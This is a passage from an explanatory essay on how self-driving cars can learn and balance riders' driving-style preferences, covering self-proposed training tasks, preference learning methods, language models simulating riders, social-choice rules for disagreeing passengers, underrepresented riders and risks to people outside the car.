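The comparison with tasks designed by people was closer. Well-chosen tasks gave the point and the runner a faster start, but self-proposed tasks soon caught up. With the ant, the tasks designed by people stayed ahead. However, when those tasks didn't match the test, training on them often worked worse than training on self-proposed ones. This counts against the usual practice in driving, where engineers choose ranges of weights to create varied traffic. Riders have no say in either method, but self-proposed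 tasks might serve them better if the engineers' ranges suit them badly.

Practice helped with the point and the ant even when an untrained network with random settings replaced the trained discriminator, making the reward functions arbitrary. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning how a body moves, whatever the goal. For a car, that would mean learning how it brakes and corners, which it needs to know for every rider.

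Newer methods choose tasks more deliberately. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes a system whose goal generator keeps training at the limit of its current ability. The system does better than pre-training with DIAYN, the algorithm Gupta and colleagues used to develop skills.

### Four ways to misrepresent riders

None of these tests involved passengers. A car that sets its own training tasks could misrepresent riders by leaving out a driving style, getting a style's frequency wrong, practising differences that riders don't care about, or lacking the features to describe what they do care about.

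The simplest way for a car's training tasks to misrepresent riders is to leave out a driving style. When Gupta and colleagues plotted their system's tasks, they found broad coverage that still missed some of the test tasks. The system learned those anyway, so a gap in training doesn't always cause failure. A rider who wants slightly gentler braking than the car has practised will probably get it, but one who wants something far outside the practised range may not. Choosing tasks by difficulty, as Pappalardo's system does, could make this worse. Driving slowly round an empty roundabout for a nervous passenger is easy, so a generator that selects difficult tasks might stop proposing it.

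Getting the frequencies wrong is harder to notice, because there are several ways to sample weights evenly and they produce different mixes of riders. In the motorway merge from earlier, with the weights on discomfort and risk at 1, a rider prefers the brisk merge if her time weight is above 0.5. If a system draws time weights evenly between 0 and 5, 90% of its simulated riders prefer the brisk merge. If it draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 5, so that each doubling is equally likely, only half do. Mutual information avoids this problem by spreading practice over results instead of weights, but the frequencies then depend on which results the discriminator can distinguish.

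That leads to wasted practice. Many of the skills in Gupta and colleagues' experiments involved jumping and falling, which were irrelevant to the test tasks. A car might learn to stop in 16 different places along a kerb. Telling those stops apart gives 4 bits of mutual information, while telling a gentle merge from a brisk one gives only 1, so the system would favour the stops. Designers could give the discriminator only what passengers feel, such as acceleration, jerk and the gap to the car in front. This would probably help a lot, but people would again be choosing what matters to riders.

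Features missing from the reward function are the hardest problem to fix, because more feedback may not help. Suppose a rider gives late braking low ratings because it frightens her, and the reward function has no term for fear. The system can only fit her ratings using the terms it has, so it may raise her weight on discomfort. The car will then take corners more gently, which she never asked for, and may still brake too late for her.

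### Does the rider have the last word?

A good defence of self-proposed tasks is that they only prepare the car, and the rider's own reward function still determines how it drives. Gupta and colleagues' results partly support this, since their system adapted to tasks quite unlike the ones it had generated.

But their system received a numerical reward throughout its attempts at a new task. A rider gives only a few answers, so the system's initial assumption about what the rider wants matters. Suppose there are two driving styles, and a system uses each style's frequency in training as the probability that a new rider wants it. If the rider answers correctly 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, each answer in favour of a style multiplies its odds by four.

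| Share of training tasks with the rider's style | After 1 answer in its favour | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rider whose style filled half of the training tasks needs one answer to make it the car's best guess. A rider whose style was rare in training needs four, all pointing the same way. If the style never appeared, no number of answers is enough. (Real systems are less rigid than this, since neural networks can sometimes adapt to things they haven't practised.)

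The defence therefore holds for a regular rider, provided that training included a style close to hers and the reward function can describe it. It is much weaker for a visitor who answers one question, because the training distribution then largely determines how the car drives.

### Naming the objectives but not the weights

People can prevent several of these failures by telling the system what could matter to riders, without saying how much each thing matters. In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) give the example of passengers, some of whom like a very steady ride while others enjoy fast acceleration. The developers can't know in advance who will get in.

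In preference-free exploration, people specify the measurements (such as smoothness, safety and progress), and a rider's reward is a weighted sum of them. The system first explores without any weights, favouring the actions it has tried least and recording what tends to happen after each one. When someone later supplies weights, the system uses its records to plan the best driving for those weights.

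This works because the exploration is about the road. How a car responds to braking on a wet bend is the same for every passenger, so the system can learn it without guessing who the passengers will be. Wu and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of practice trips needed grows no faster than

d × H³ × S × A / ε²

Here d is the number of objectives, H is the number of steps in a trip, S is the number of possible situations, A is the number of possible actions, and ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in reward. If there are more objectives than situations, S replaces d. Going from three objectives to six doubles the amount of practice, and halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples it. They also prove that no method can do much better, though the two results still differ by a factor of H.

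The guarantee covers every possible set of weights, so riders with rare preferences, such as the 1% who want a very slow ride, get the same accuracy as everyone else. The operator doesn't have to choose between them and the average rider. This is an advantage over inventing tasks and hoping they cover everyone.

Wu and colleagues also consider a system that learns while serving a series of customers, each of whom states their weights at the start. Even if an adversary picks the most difficult customers, total regret over K trips grows only with the square root of K, so the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero. In a small simulation, the best single policy for everyone did much worse, with regret growing in proportion to the number of trips.

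The proofs assume a finite list of situations, but a car's cameras produce far too many different images to list. The guarantee also covers only weighted sums of the objectives that people named. If nobody includes the fear of late braking, the system can serve every weighting of smoothness, safety and speed and still frighten a rider. The system must also learn the rider's weights, which again requires queries.

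### Tasks that ask the rider something

A car can also propose tasks to learn about its rider. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that watches one person perform many tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions would explain the person's behaviour on a single task, so the system needs several tasks, which can be enough if it chooses them well.

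In the model, a person has a private reward function that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. In the parallel parking example, the known reward is for getting into the space, while the private reward includes courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The system varies the known reward and observes when the person's behaviour changes.

In the merge example, suppose a rider's weights on discomfort and risk are both 1 and her time weight is 0.3, but the car's only information is that the time weight is between 0 and 1. In a simulator, the car can set how much longer the gentle merge takes.

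- At 8 seconds, anyone with a time weight below 0.5 chooses the gentle merge. She does, so her weight is between 0 and 0.5.
- At 16 seconds, the tipping point is 0.25. She chooses the brisk merge, so her weight is between 0.25 and 0.5.
- At 10.7 seconds, the tipping point is 0.375. She chooses the gentle merge, so her weight is between 0.25 and 0.375.

Each choice halves the range, so after seven choices it is less than 0.01 wide. This is why the number of demonstrations Amin and colleagues need grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Their method runs such a search on every part of the reward function at once.

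These tasks can't misrepresent the rider the way invented ones can, because she responds to each of them herself. But the method assumes that people always behave optimally. If she chose correctly 80% of the time, all seven choices would be right in 21% of sessions, and one early mistake would permanently confine the search to the wrong half. Someone who demonstrates by driving may also reveal how she likes to drive, which often differs from how she likes to be driven.

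On a real road, traffic determines which tasks the car faces. For that case, Amin and colleagues have the system propose how to act, and a person corrects it only if the result would be noticeably bad. The number of corrections has an upper limit that grows as d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features in the reward function and ε is how far a result can fall short of the best before it counts as noticeably bad. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the limit. The system may never identify the whole reward function this way, but it doesn't need to if it keeps meeting the same kinds of junction.

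### Software that fills in the answers

Other methods start with some human judgements and use software to produce more. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, begin with recordings labelled with rewards for many tasks. They train a network to predict those rewards. The system then collects new experience, and the network labels it with synthetic rewards.

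A system that learns to adapt only from old recordings can fail when it has to adapt to its own behaviour, which may be jerkier than the smooth human control in the recordings. Letting the system practise on its own experience fixed much of this problem. On a range of simulated walking and manipulation tasks, it performed as well as a system that received true rewards throughout.

But the extra labels contain no new information about what people want. During the second phase, Pong and colleagues stop training the network that predicts rewards, because no new true rewards arrive. Suppose a company collects 1,000 rated rides, ten of them from people who get carsick, and uses them to label a million more. It could end up with 10,000 rides labelled for carsick riders, but every label would still be based on the original ten. If those ten people happened to dislike roundabouts, the 10,000 labels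 would reflect that dislike too.

In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes six reward functions as computer code from a description of the task. The system trains a policy on each one and makes videos of the results. A person picks the best and the worst, and the model writes six more. Five rounds take 49 comparisons. With a simulated person choosing, ICPL beat older methods on seven of nine robot tasks and tied on the two easiest, even though the older methods used 15,000 comparisons.

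Real people were less consistent, but their choices still mattered. One volunteer was teaching a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. In the first round, the volunteer passed over a version that got off the ground by lifting one leg, though a score based on height would have favored it. The volunteer chose one that tried to jump with both legs and failed. Later versions bent both legs and jumped convincingly, and 17 of 20 other people preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

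This is a promising way to discover preferences that riders can't put into words, although riders would have to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained. Yu and colleagues also found that results depend on the variety of the initial reward functions, and they rely on the model to provide that variety. If all six proposals assume that passengers want to arrive quickly, a rider who doesn't can only choose the least hurried of them.

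*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to choose between the two robot movements in each pair. A separate reward model learns from these choices. The system keeps a choice if the two models broadly agree and reverses it if they strongly disagree. People label some of the uncertain pairs in between. On five robot tasks, this approach matched or outperformed existing methods with up to half as many human labels.

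Asking people questions mainly when the system is uncertain is a sensible use of their time for robots opening doors, since everybody agrees on what an open door is. With riders, two models could confidently predict the same wrong preference. If both have learned that passengers like gentle merges, the system won't be uncertain about merges, so a rider who likes brisk ones will see few questions about them.

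### Can a model stand in for a rider?

Tests from 2026 suggest that models can predict roughly what a group of people will prefer, but predict individuals' preferences poorly. The driving tests compare models with pooled human judgements, so they test only predictions about groups.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the path people preferred from each of 862 pairs of possible paths for a car. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the path closer to what the human driver had done scored 71%. The paper's own system scored 83% after training on human judgements. It uses a vision-language model to decide which driving rules matter in a scene and ordinary code to take the measurements. For example, it might ignore lane keeping when the car has to move round an obstacle.

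Even a score of 83% is weak evidence about riders' tastes. GPT-4 produced the preference labels and people then checked them, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with another model. Sun and colleagues also removed pairs with no clear preference, which makes the test of driving quality cleaner but may exclude the pairs on which a hurried rider and a nervous one would disagree.

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the best of 12 paths proposed by a driving model, using Waymo's dataset of rare situations. Its choices scored 7.30 with human raters, barely above the 7.23 for the paths the driving model ranked most likely. The researchers had more success when they used the choices for training.

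| Further training for the driving model | Rater feedback score, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.29 |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 |
| Copying the path that raters liked best | 7.84 |
| Copying that path, plus raters' preferences | 8.01 |
| Copying that path, plus Gemini's preferences | **8.16** |

Gemini's preferences worked poorly in place of human judgement but were useful when added to it. Adding them helped more than adding the raters' own preferences, possibly because Gemini supplied 11 comparisons per scene and the raters only three. This is good evidence for using models to teach a car what sensible driving looks like. It doesn't show that Gemini can tell one rider from another, because the score pools the raters' opinions.

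The most direct test of simulating individuals concerns chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using a profile of their background and their own description of their values. Across the whole group, the simulated preferences correlated almost perfectly with the real ones, at 0.98 to 0.99.

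The match was much worse for individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32% when it held the conversations itself in their place. Guessing would score 25%. People aren't perfectly consistent either, and the favourite implied by a person's own ratings matched their ranking only 69% of the time. GPT-4o's 40% is therefore about a third of the way from guessing to the person's own consistency. The order of the chatbots also biased GPT-4o when it held the conversations itself. It ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while real people were close to even.

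Both results can be true. Suppose 70% of riders prefer gentle merges and a model predicts "gentle" for everybody. The model is right that gentle merges are more popular, but wrong about every rider who prefers brisk ones. An operator could reasonably use it to choose between two default styles, but not to set the style for a particular passenger.

Models also tend to make people more alike than they are. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 people who crossed in front of a real self-driving car with 20 model personas, based on those people, that "crossed" in a video simulation. The average times before crossing were close, at 5.07 seconds for people and 5.25 for personas. But the personas' times varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.72 seconds compared with 1.67 for people. If a similar gap applied to passengers, a company that tested its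 car on personas would see less than half of the variation among its customers, and would mostly miss the boldest and the most cautious.

Giving the personas more detail didn't always make them more lifelike. In an early version, Gui and colleagues gave them the raw questionnaire answers, and some personas didn't move. One stayed put at a green crossing light and gave its low neuroticism score as the reason. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which personas misrepresented, stereotyped and flattened the groups they were meant to represent.

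*See2Refine* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It uses a vision-language model's feedback to improve the signals that self-driving cars show to pedestrians, such as animated eyes or a light bar. Most of the improvements also showed up in ratings from eighteen people. But nearly everyone agrees on which signals are clear, so a model's general judgement is better suited to this task than to choosing how hard to brake for a particular passenger.

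Kirk and colleagues' participants gave personalisation an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 when it was based on preferences they had actively expressed, and 52 when software inferred their preferences from things like their background or chat history. Riders might likewise find a car that guesses their style from their age less acceptable than one that asks them, even if the guess is accurate.

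On the other hand, misjudging one rider's preferences may matter less than it seems. When Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on each person's own preferences and another on everyone's preferences pooled, people liked the individual version only slightly more. If driving is similar, a good default built from a varied group of riders would provide most of the benefit, and a poor guess about one rider would make her ride only slightly worse. But a chatbot can adjust to what someone types, while a car that doesn't ask must infer what its passenger wants without being told.

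## How should one driving style serve riders who disagree?

When riders disagree and the car can drive only one way, it should first avoid driving styles that some of them can't stand, and only then try to raise average satisfaction. This is a judgement about fairness that riders' choices alone can't settle, because those choices show which ride each person prefers but not how bad one person's nausea is compared with another's delay.

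One style often has to serve many people. A robotaxi company needs a default for new riders because it knows nothing about them yet. Two people who share a car feel the same braking, whatever their settings. A company that trains one policy for its whole fleet, with no settings, gives every rider the same style permanently.

Most research on personal driving styles leaves out riders who disagree. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, tune a simulated car for a single passenger, and *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that most work on personalised robots also assumes one user. Families already have this problem. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers describe switching off the driver-assistance system because their passengers are uncomfortable. One driver quotes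 their wife: "You're not using that thing with the kids in the car."

### The same riders under different rules

Suppose half the riders love brisk driving and the other half love gentle driving. Nobody likes the middling style much, but nobody hates it.

| | Brisk | Gentle | Middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the brisk half | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Score from the gentle half | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Average score | **5** | **5** | 3 |
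| Score of the worst-off riders | 0 | 0 | **3** |

A company that wants the highest total satisfaction could pick either extreme, since both average 5. A company that wants to protect the worst-off rider would pick the middling style, which gives everyone 3. A majority vote would tie, but with one more fan of brisk driving, brisk would beat both other styles. It would still win even if the riders who prefer gentle driving rated it −100 instead of 0.

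Protecting the worst-off looks attractive here because the groups are the same size. If 99 riders in 100 preferred brisk driving, the rule would still require the middling style. Those 99 would each lose 7 points so that one rider could gain 3.

One rule in between, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to people who are badly off, for example by adding up the square roots of the scores. For one rider from each half, brisk then gets 3.16 (√10 + √0) and middling gets 3.46 (√3 + √3), so middling wins. But if the designers raise the scores to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, the extremes win again. The riders' scores don't determine which power to use, so somebody has to choose it.

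People who often travel together can do better by taking turns. If two commuters alternate between brisk and gentle rides, each averages 5, which is better for both than a middling ride every day. This doesn't help strangers who share one trip, and it fails if one commuter finds the bad days so unpleasant that they stop coming.

### Comparing one rider's dislike with another's

Doubling the brisk half's scores to 20, 0 and 6 changes the averages to 10 for brisk, 5 for gentle and 4.5 for middling, so brisk gives the most total satisfaction. Yet the brisk half still ranks the three styles in the same order. The doubling matters only if 20 points for one person means twice as much satisfaction as 10 points for another.

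Protecting the worst-off still selects the middling style after the doubling, but it also depends on comparing scores between riders. If the gentle half's original scores were all 5 points higher, perhaps because these riders enjoy any ride, they would be 5 for brisk, 15 for gentle and 8 for middling. The worst-off riders would then get 5 with brisk and 3 with middling, so the rule would switch to brisk. Maximizing total satisfaction would still select the same style as before, because every style's total rises by the same amount.

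The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that maximising the total requires comparing people's gains and losses, while protecting the worst-off requires comparing how well off they are to begin with. Comparing gains and losses could mean judging, for example, whether switching to a brisk style helps one rider more than it hurts another.

Combining people's preferences is harder without comparing their welfare. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule must always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that groups can make choices without comparing people's welfare, but argues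 that these comparisons are necessary in a broader sense.

The usual choice model can't separate how strongly a rider feels from how reliably they choose. It multiplies the difference in cost by the rider's reliability, β, so a rider who cares twice as much gives the same answers as one who is twice as reliable. If the company inferred strength of preference from consistency, careful people would get more say than distracted ones. According to *MixDPO* (2026), learning methods generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

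Better questions can recover part of the missing information. Suppose 100 riders each choose once between brisk and gentle, and they split evenly. They might all be indifferent, or half might love each style. Asking everyone a second time separates these cases, since indifferent riders repeat their first answer only half the time and devoted ones nearly always do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. It adds that the time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. These methods still need an assumption about how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

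Riders' scores are easier to compare when they measure something concrete, such as nausea or delay, rather than private satisfaction, because nausea and delay are fairly similar from one person to the next. Most people would agree that twenty minutes of nausea is worse than arriving three minutes late, which is a good reason to make the default gentler than the average rider would choose.

A company can also count the people who find a ride unacceptable. The encyclopedia calls this a head-count rule, and it requires only that "unacceptable" means roughly the same to everyone. If the line for an acceptable ride is at 2 points in the original example, half the riders find the brisk style unacceptable, half find the gentle style unacceptable, and nobody finds the middling style unacceptable. A car could ask riders, "Would you take a ride like this again?" The rule ignores how far below the line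 people fall, so it is too crude to use alone, but it is a sensible first test for a default.

### Averaging the settings

If each rider's score is a weighted sum, averaging everyone's weights gives the same answer as averaging their scores, so it also maximises total satisfaction. It doesn't always find a compromise, and it can't produce the middling merge from the motorway example because no set of positive weights selects it.

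It also makes the scale of each rider's weights matter, although scale makes no difference when the car serves only one person. For example, the rider from the motorway merge has weights of 1, 1 and 1, and the cautious rider has weights of 0.3, 1 and 2.

| How engineers scale each rider's weights | Average weights (time, discomfort, risk) | Cost of brisk merge | Cost of gentle merge |
|---|---|---|---|
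| Leave them as they are | 0.65, 1, 1.5 | **7.0** | 7.7 |
| Make them add up to 1 | 0.21, 0.32, 0.47 | **2.2** | 2.5 |
| Set the weight on time to 1 | 1, 2.17, 3.83 | 16.3 | **14.0** |

Each rider alone would get the same merge under all three conventions. Together, they would get the brisk merge if the weights add up to one, as in Surmann and colleagues' system, and the gentle merge if engineers express everything in seconds. An engineer who chooses a convention could therefore settle the riders' disagreement without realising that they disagree.

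Averaging became prominent through work on crash dilemmas, including *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which estimated weights for 1.3 million people. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects a minority. They treat each group's weights as a vector, scale the vectors to the same length, and calculate how often the average produces the minority's choice when the two groups disagree. This fraction is always smaller than the minority's share of the population, and it falls as the groups' weights move further apart.

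For driving styles the shortfall is modest. Suppose 30% of riders care only about comfort and 70% only about time, which is as far apart as positive weights can be. By Feffer and colleagues' formula, the minority wins about 26% of disputes. A 10% minority wins about 7%. (The formula assumes that every kind of difference between manoeuvres is equally common, which real traffic won't match.)

Exaggeration is a bigger problem, because if both groups report their weights strategically, the majority can cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues show that either the reports never stabilize or the majority wins every dispute. Thousands of strangers are unlikely to coordinate like this, but a few people sharing a car could easily learn to move a slider further than the setting they actually want.

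Using the median instead of the average removes much of the riders' incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five people in a shared van want comfort levels of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The average is 5.2, and the person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.6 by asking for 10. The median is 4 either way. This works if everyone likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite, which is plausible for one slider, but it doesn't automatically extend to several weights at once. The median also ignores how unhappy the people at the ends are, so the van would still drive at 4 even if the person who wants 9 gets carsick.

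### What pooled choices add up to

Many learning systems pool everyone's choices, discard the names and fit one reward function, rather than giving each person separate weights. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study how hidden context affects this method. Hidden context is anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering or whether they feel ill.

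They prove that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each option equals the rate in the data, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The scores must therefore put the options in the same order as their actual win rates.

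Here is what that can do to a minority of carsick riders, with made-up scores.

| | Score from 80% of riders | Score from the 20% who get carsick | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 6 | −10 | 2.8 | **80%** |
| Middling | 5 | 4 | **4.8** | 50% |
| Gentle | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 20% |

The pooled reward function ranks the brisk style first, although it has the lowest average score. Compared with the middling style, it gives the majority one more point and the carsick riders 14 fewer. Changing the carsick riders' score for brisk from −10 to −1,000 would not affect the ranking, because they would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to leave out grants for poorer students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

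One advantage of ignoring extreme scores is that it stops a few people with very strong views from dictating everyone's ride, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues consider real.

The Borda count doesn't always side with the majority either. Halpern and colleagues write that it rewards broad acceptability, so it can favour a compromise over an option that a narrow majority loves. But the result depends on which options people compare. Suppose 55% of riders prefer a brisk merge to a gentle one, so brisk wins. The researchers then add a second gentle merge that is two seconds slower, which everyone likes slightly less than the first. The first gentle merge beats brisk 45% of the time and the slower merge 100% of the time, an average of 72.5%. Brisk still averages only 55%, so the system switches to gentle although no rider has changed their mind.

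Whoever picks the clips for the comparison can therefore affect the outcome, even by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone must first decide how similar two merges have to be to count as near-duplicates.

Fitting a weighted sum to the pooled choices can also produce a reward function that ranks one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues report a proof of this by Ge and colleagues. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit the rest. The proof shows only that such cases exist, so they may be rare on the road, but a company could easily check for them.

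Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average score. They propose estimating a range of scores for each option, so that designers can see where people disagree. They tested this on judgements of chatbot answers, some about helpfulness and some about harm. One version of the model explained 89% and 77% of the variation when it learned from each kind separately, but only 53% when it learned from both together. This drop revealed the hidden disagreement without anyone having to label it.

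A driving company could use the same method to find merges its riders disagree about. It could then choose the style that scores best among, say, the unhappiest tenth of riders. This would be one way to protect the worst-off, though the company would still have to choose the cutoff.

Robotaxi companies also have an advantage over chatbot developers because riders have accounts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the best single policy for different types of people may require knowing who gave each answer, information that is often missing. A company that links answers to riders can group riders with similar tastes and check how each group fares. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that does this and then raises the score of the worst-off group.

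### Asking about comfort and speed separately

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues ask people to compare driving on several criteria instead of only asking which ride is better. They illustrate the idea with two policies, one built for comfort and one for speed. In an overall comparison, 60% prefer the comfortable one. But a policy that switches randomly between the two beats both, because it is acceptable on comfort and on speed. Standard theory rules this out because it treats a mixture as no better than the best of its parts.

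Their method needs a target set, which says what combinations of scores are good enough. One example requires a policy to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed. The method then looks for the mixture of policies, π, that stays closest to the target set, S, against its toughest rival, π′:

choose π to minimise the largest distance, over all π′, between the scores of π against π′ and S

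The result is called a Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Any weighted sum of the criteria is a special case, but some target sets produce winners that no weighted sum can produce.

Bhatia and colleagues built five simulated driving policies, A to E, and recorded them on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. Fifty people recruited online compared every pair on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and also said which car they would rather ride in. Policy C won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights people said they used.

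The researchers had fixed two target sets in advance, which produced two mixtures. A new group of 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. One mixture, mostly policy E with some C, beat C by 66% to 34%. For the other mixture, 71% of people preferred C.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If people were evenly split, a given mixture would do as well as the winning one about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the two tested would do so is closer to 6%. People also watched the driving instead of feeling it, and a car that changes style every few seconds might be more annoying to ride in than to watch.

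Only the target set differed between the winning and losing mixtures, so the losing one is just as informative. The method moves the value judgement from the weights to the target set, which the researchers chose themselves. The public could debate a target set more easily than a set of weights, though. A rider can disagree with the claim that "at least 40% of people must find this more comfortable than any alternative", while a discomfort weight of 0.32 means little to anyone outside the engineering team.

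### Who is missing from the data?

Even a fair rule for combining preferences gives unfair results if it leaves people out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that if paid labellers don't represent the public, the system combines their preferences by some implicit rule and the result isn't what society prefers.

Occasional riders' preferences are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a company follows the efficient plan from earlier and asks each regular rider 13 questions and each occasional rider one. With 100 regular riders and 900 occasional ones, it collects 1,300 answers from the first group and 900 from the second, so a tenth of the riders supply 59% of the data. Giving each rider equal weight would correct this. The correction matters most for the default driving style, because it mainly serves new riders but most of the answers come from regular ones.

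People prone to motion sickness may disappear from the data because of how the car drives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new riders feel sick when the car drives briskly by default, and only 20 of them come back, compared with 720 of the other 900. The share of riders who felt sick would fall from 10% of new riders to less than 3% of returning ones. A survey of returning riders would then overstate how much people like the brisk default, because most of those it made sick would be missing.

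Many people get motion sick. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, in which 46% had felt motion sick in the previous five years. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* cites an estimate that 6% to 10% of American adults would often, usually or always feel some sickness in fully automated cars. Recordings of human driving won't reveal which riders get sick because, as *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* notes, drivers rarely do.

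Children are probably the largest gap in rider feedback. According to *Prevalence of Motion Sickness Among Saudi Residents*, motion sickness peaks between the ages of 6 and 12. Few children that age have a robotaxi account, so a parent answers the questions about the ride, even though the child may be more prone to motion sickness.

Sickness also makes compromise harder, because it builds up over a trip and can have a threshold. One of Mo and colleagues' simulated passengers, Zoey, enjoys speed until her symptoms reach 1 on a scale where 10 means vomiting. Her score then drops from at most 1 to −1,000. A style halfway between brisk and gentle might still take her past the threshold, just a few minutes later than the brisk one would. For someone like her, the middling ride in the first example would score close to 0 instead of 3, and the worst-off rule would no longer produce a compromise.

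Older and disabled riders' preferences may be missing for more practical reasons. A blind rider can't answer a question that appears only on a touchscreen, or see the brake lights ahead that warn other passengers of a stop. Guessing what these riders want is risky. Motion sickness declines after the sixth decade, and some older people are more comfortable with a driving style faster than their own, so a company might be wrong to assume that older people want a very gentle ride. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) warns that cars that misread what passengers want could disproportionately harm vulnerable ones. One view among the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is that system designers carry the main responsibility for fairness, especially where failures would hurt the people least able to influence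 the car.

The company can cheaply reach some of the riders its surveys miss. It can survey people who took one ride and never returned, offer questions by voice, and let parents report how a child felt. It can also recruit and pay riders who get carsick, since an ordinary sample of a few hundred returning customers may contain hardly any.

### Do personal settings remove the problem?

Riders don't have to agree if each can have their own setting. This mostly works for a regular rider who travels alone, because how gently the car brakes affects no other passengers, though it can affect people outside the car. Kotian, Pool and Happee (2025) argue in *Personalizing motion sickness models* that people differ so much in susceptibility that countermeasures have to work at a personal level, which no default can do.

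But a personal setting needs a default, and a visitor who takes one trip experiences only that default. Even a rider who chooses a setting may get a group's average. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* points out that two people who both ask for "aggressive" driving can disagree about following distances, acceleration and overtaking. If the car has one aggressive mode, its designers have already made those choices for both riders. Systems that learn from a few answers also rely on earlier riders' preferences, so people whose tastes are missing from that data get the worst personal settings too.

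If anything, personal settings make shared rides harder, because each passenger arrives with a separate profile. The simplest solution is to follow the profile of whoever booked the car, which gives the other passenger no say. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* offers an alternative, tested in a case study of a robot assisting a caregiver and the person they care for. The robot treats each preference as an argument and recalculates that argument's strength as new information arrives. In a car, "I feel sick" would count against brisk driving and "our train leaves in twenty minutes" would count for it. This method uses reasons that averaging scores would leave out, though someone still has to set each argument's initial strength.

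Riders may welcome a car that helps settle their disagreements. Participants in *MAP* (2025), a study of software that plans for groups, found it draining to resolve conflicts over preferences and thought the task suited AI. For high-stakes decisions, they wanted the software to suggest a solution and people to confirm it. A similar arrangement seems right for a shared car. The car should slow down as soon as one passenger feels ill, since this usually delays the other by only a few minutes. But the passengers should be able to overrule it, because the delay could make them miss a flight that the car may have no information about.

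## Which trade-offs may a rider make at other people's risk?

A rider may trade smoothness against time fairly freely, because the rider bears most of the discomfort or delay, but may put other people at extra risk only within a limit that no rider can change. Unlike a passenger who shares the car, a cyclist it overtakes can't object to the rider's settings and probably doesn't know they exist.

### Costs that leave the car

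A jolt or a late arrival mainly affects the rider, while a short gap to the car in front or a narrow pass around a cyclist endangers other people. Many settings affect both the rider's comfort or arrival time and other people's safety.

A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a comfort setting limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 32 metres, and would hit a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at about 31 km/h. Comfort limits therefore have to switch off in an emergency. But unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too, because the car behind may not stop in time.

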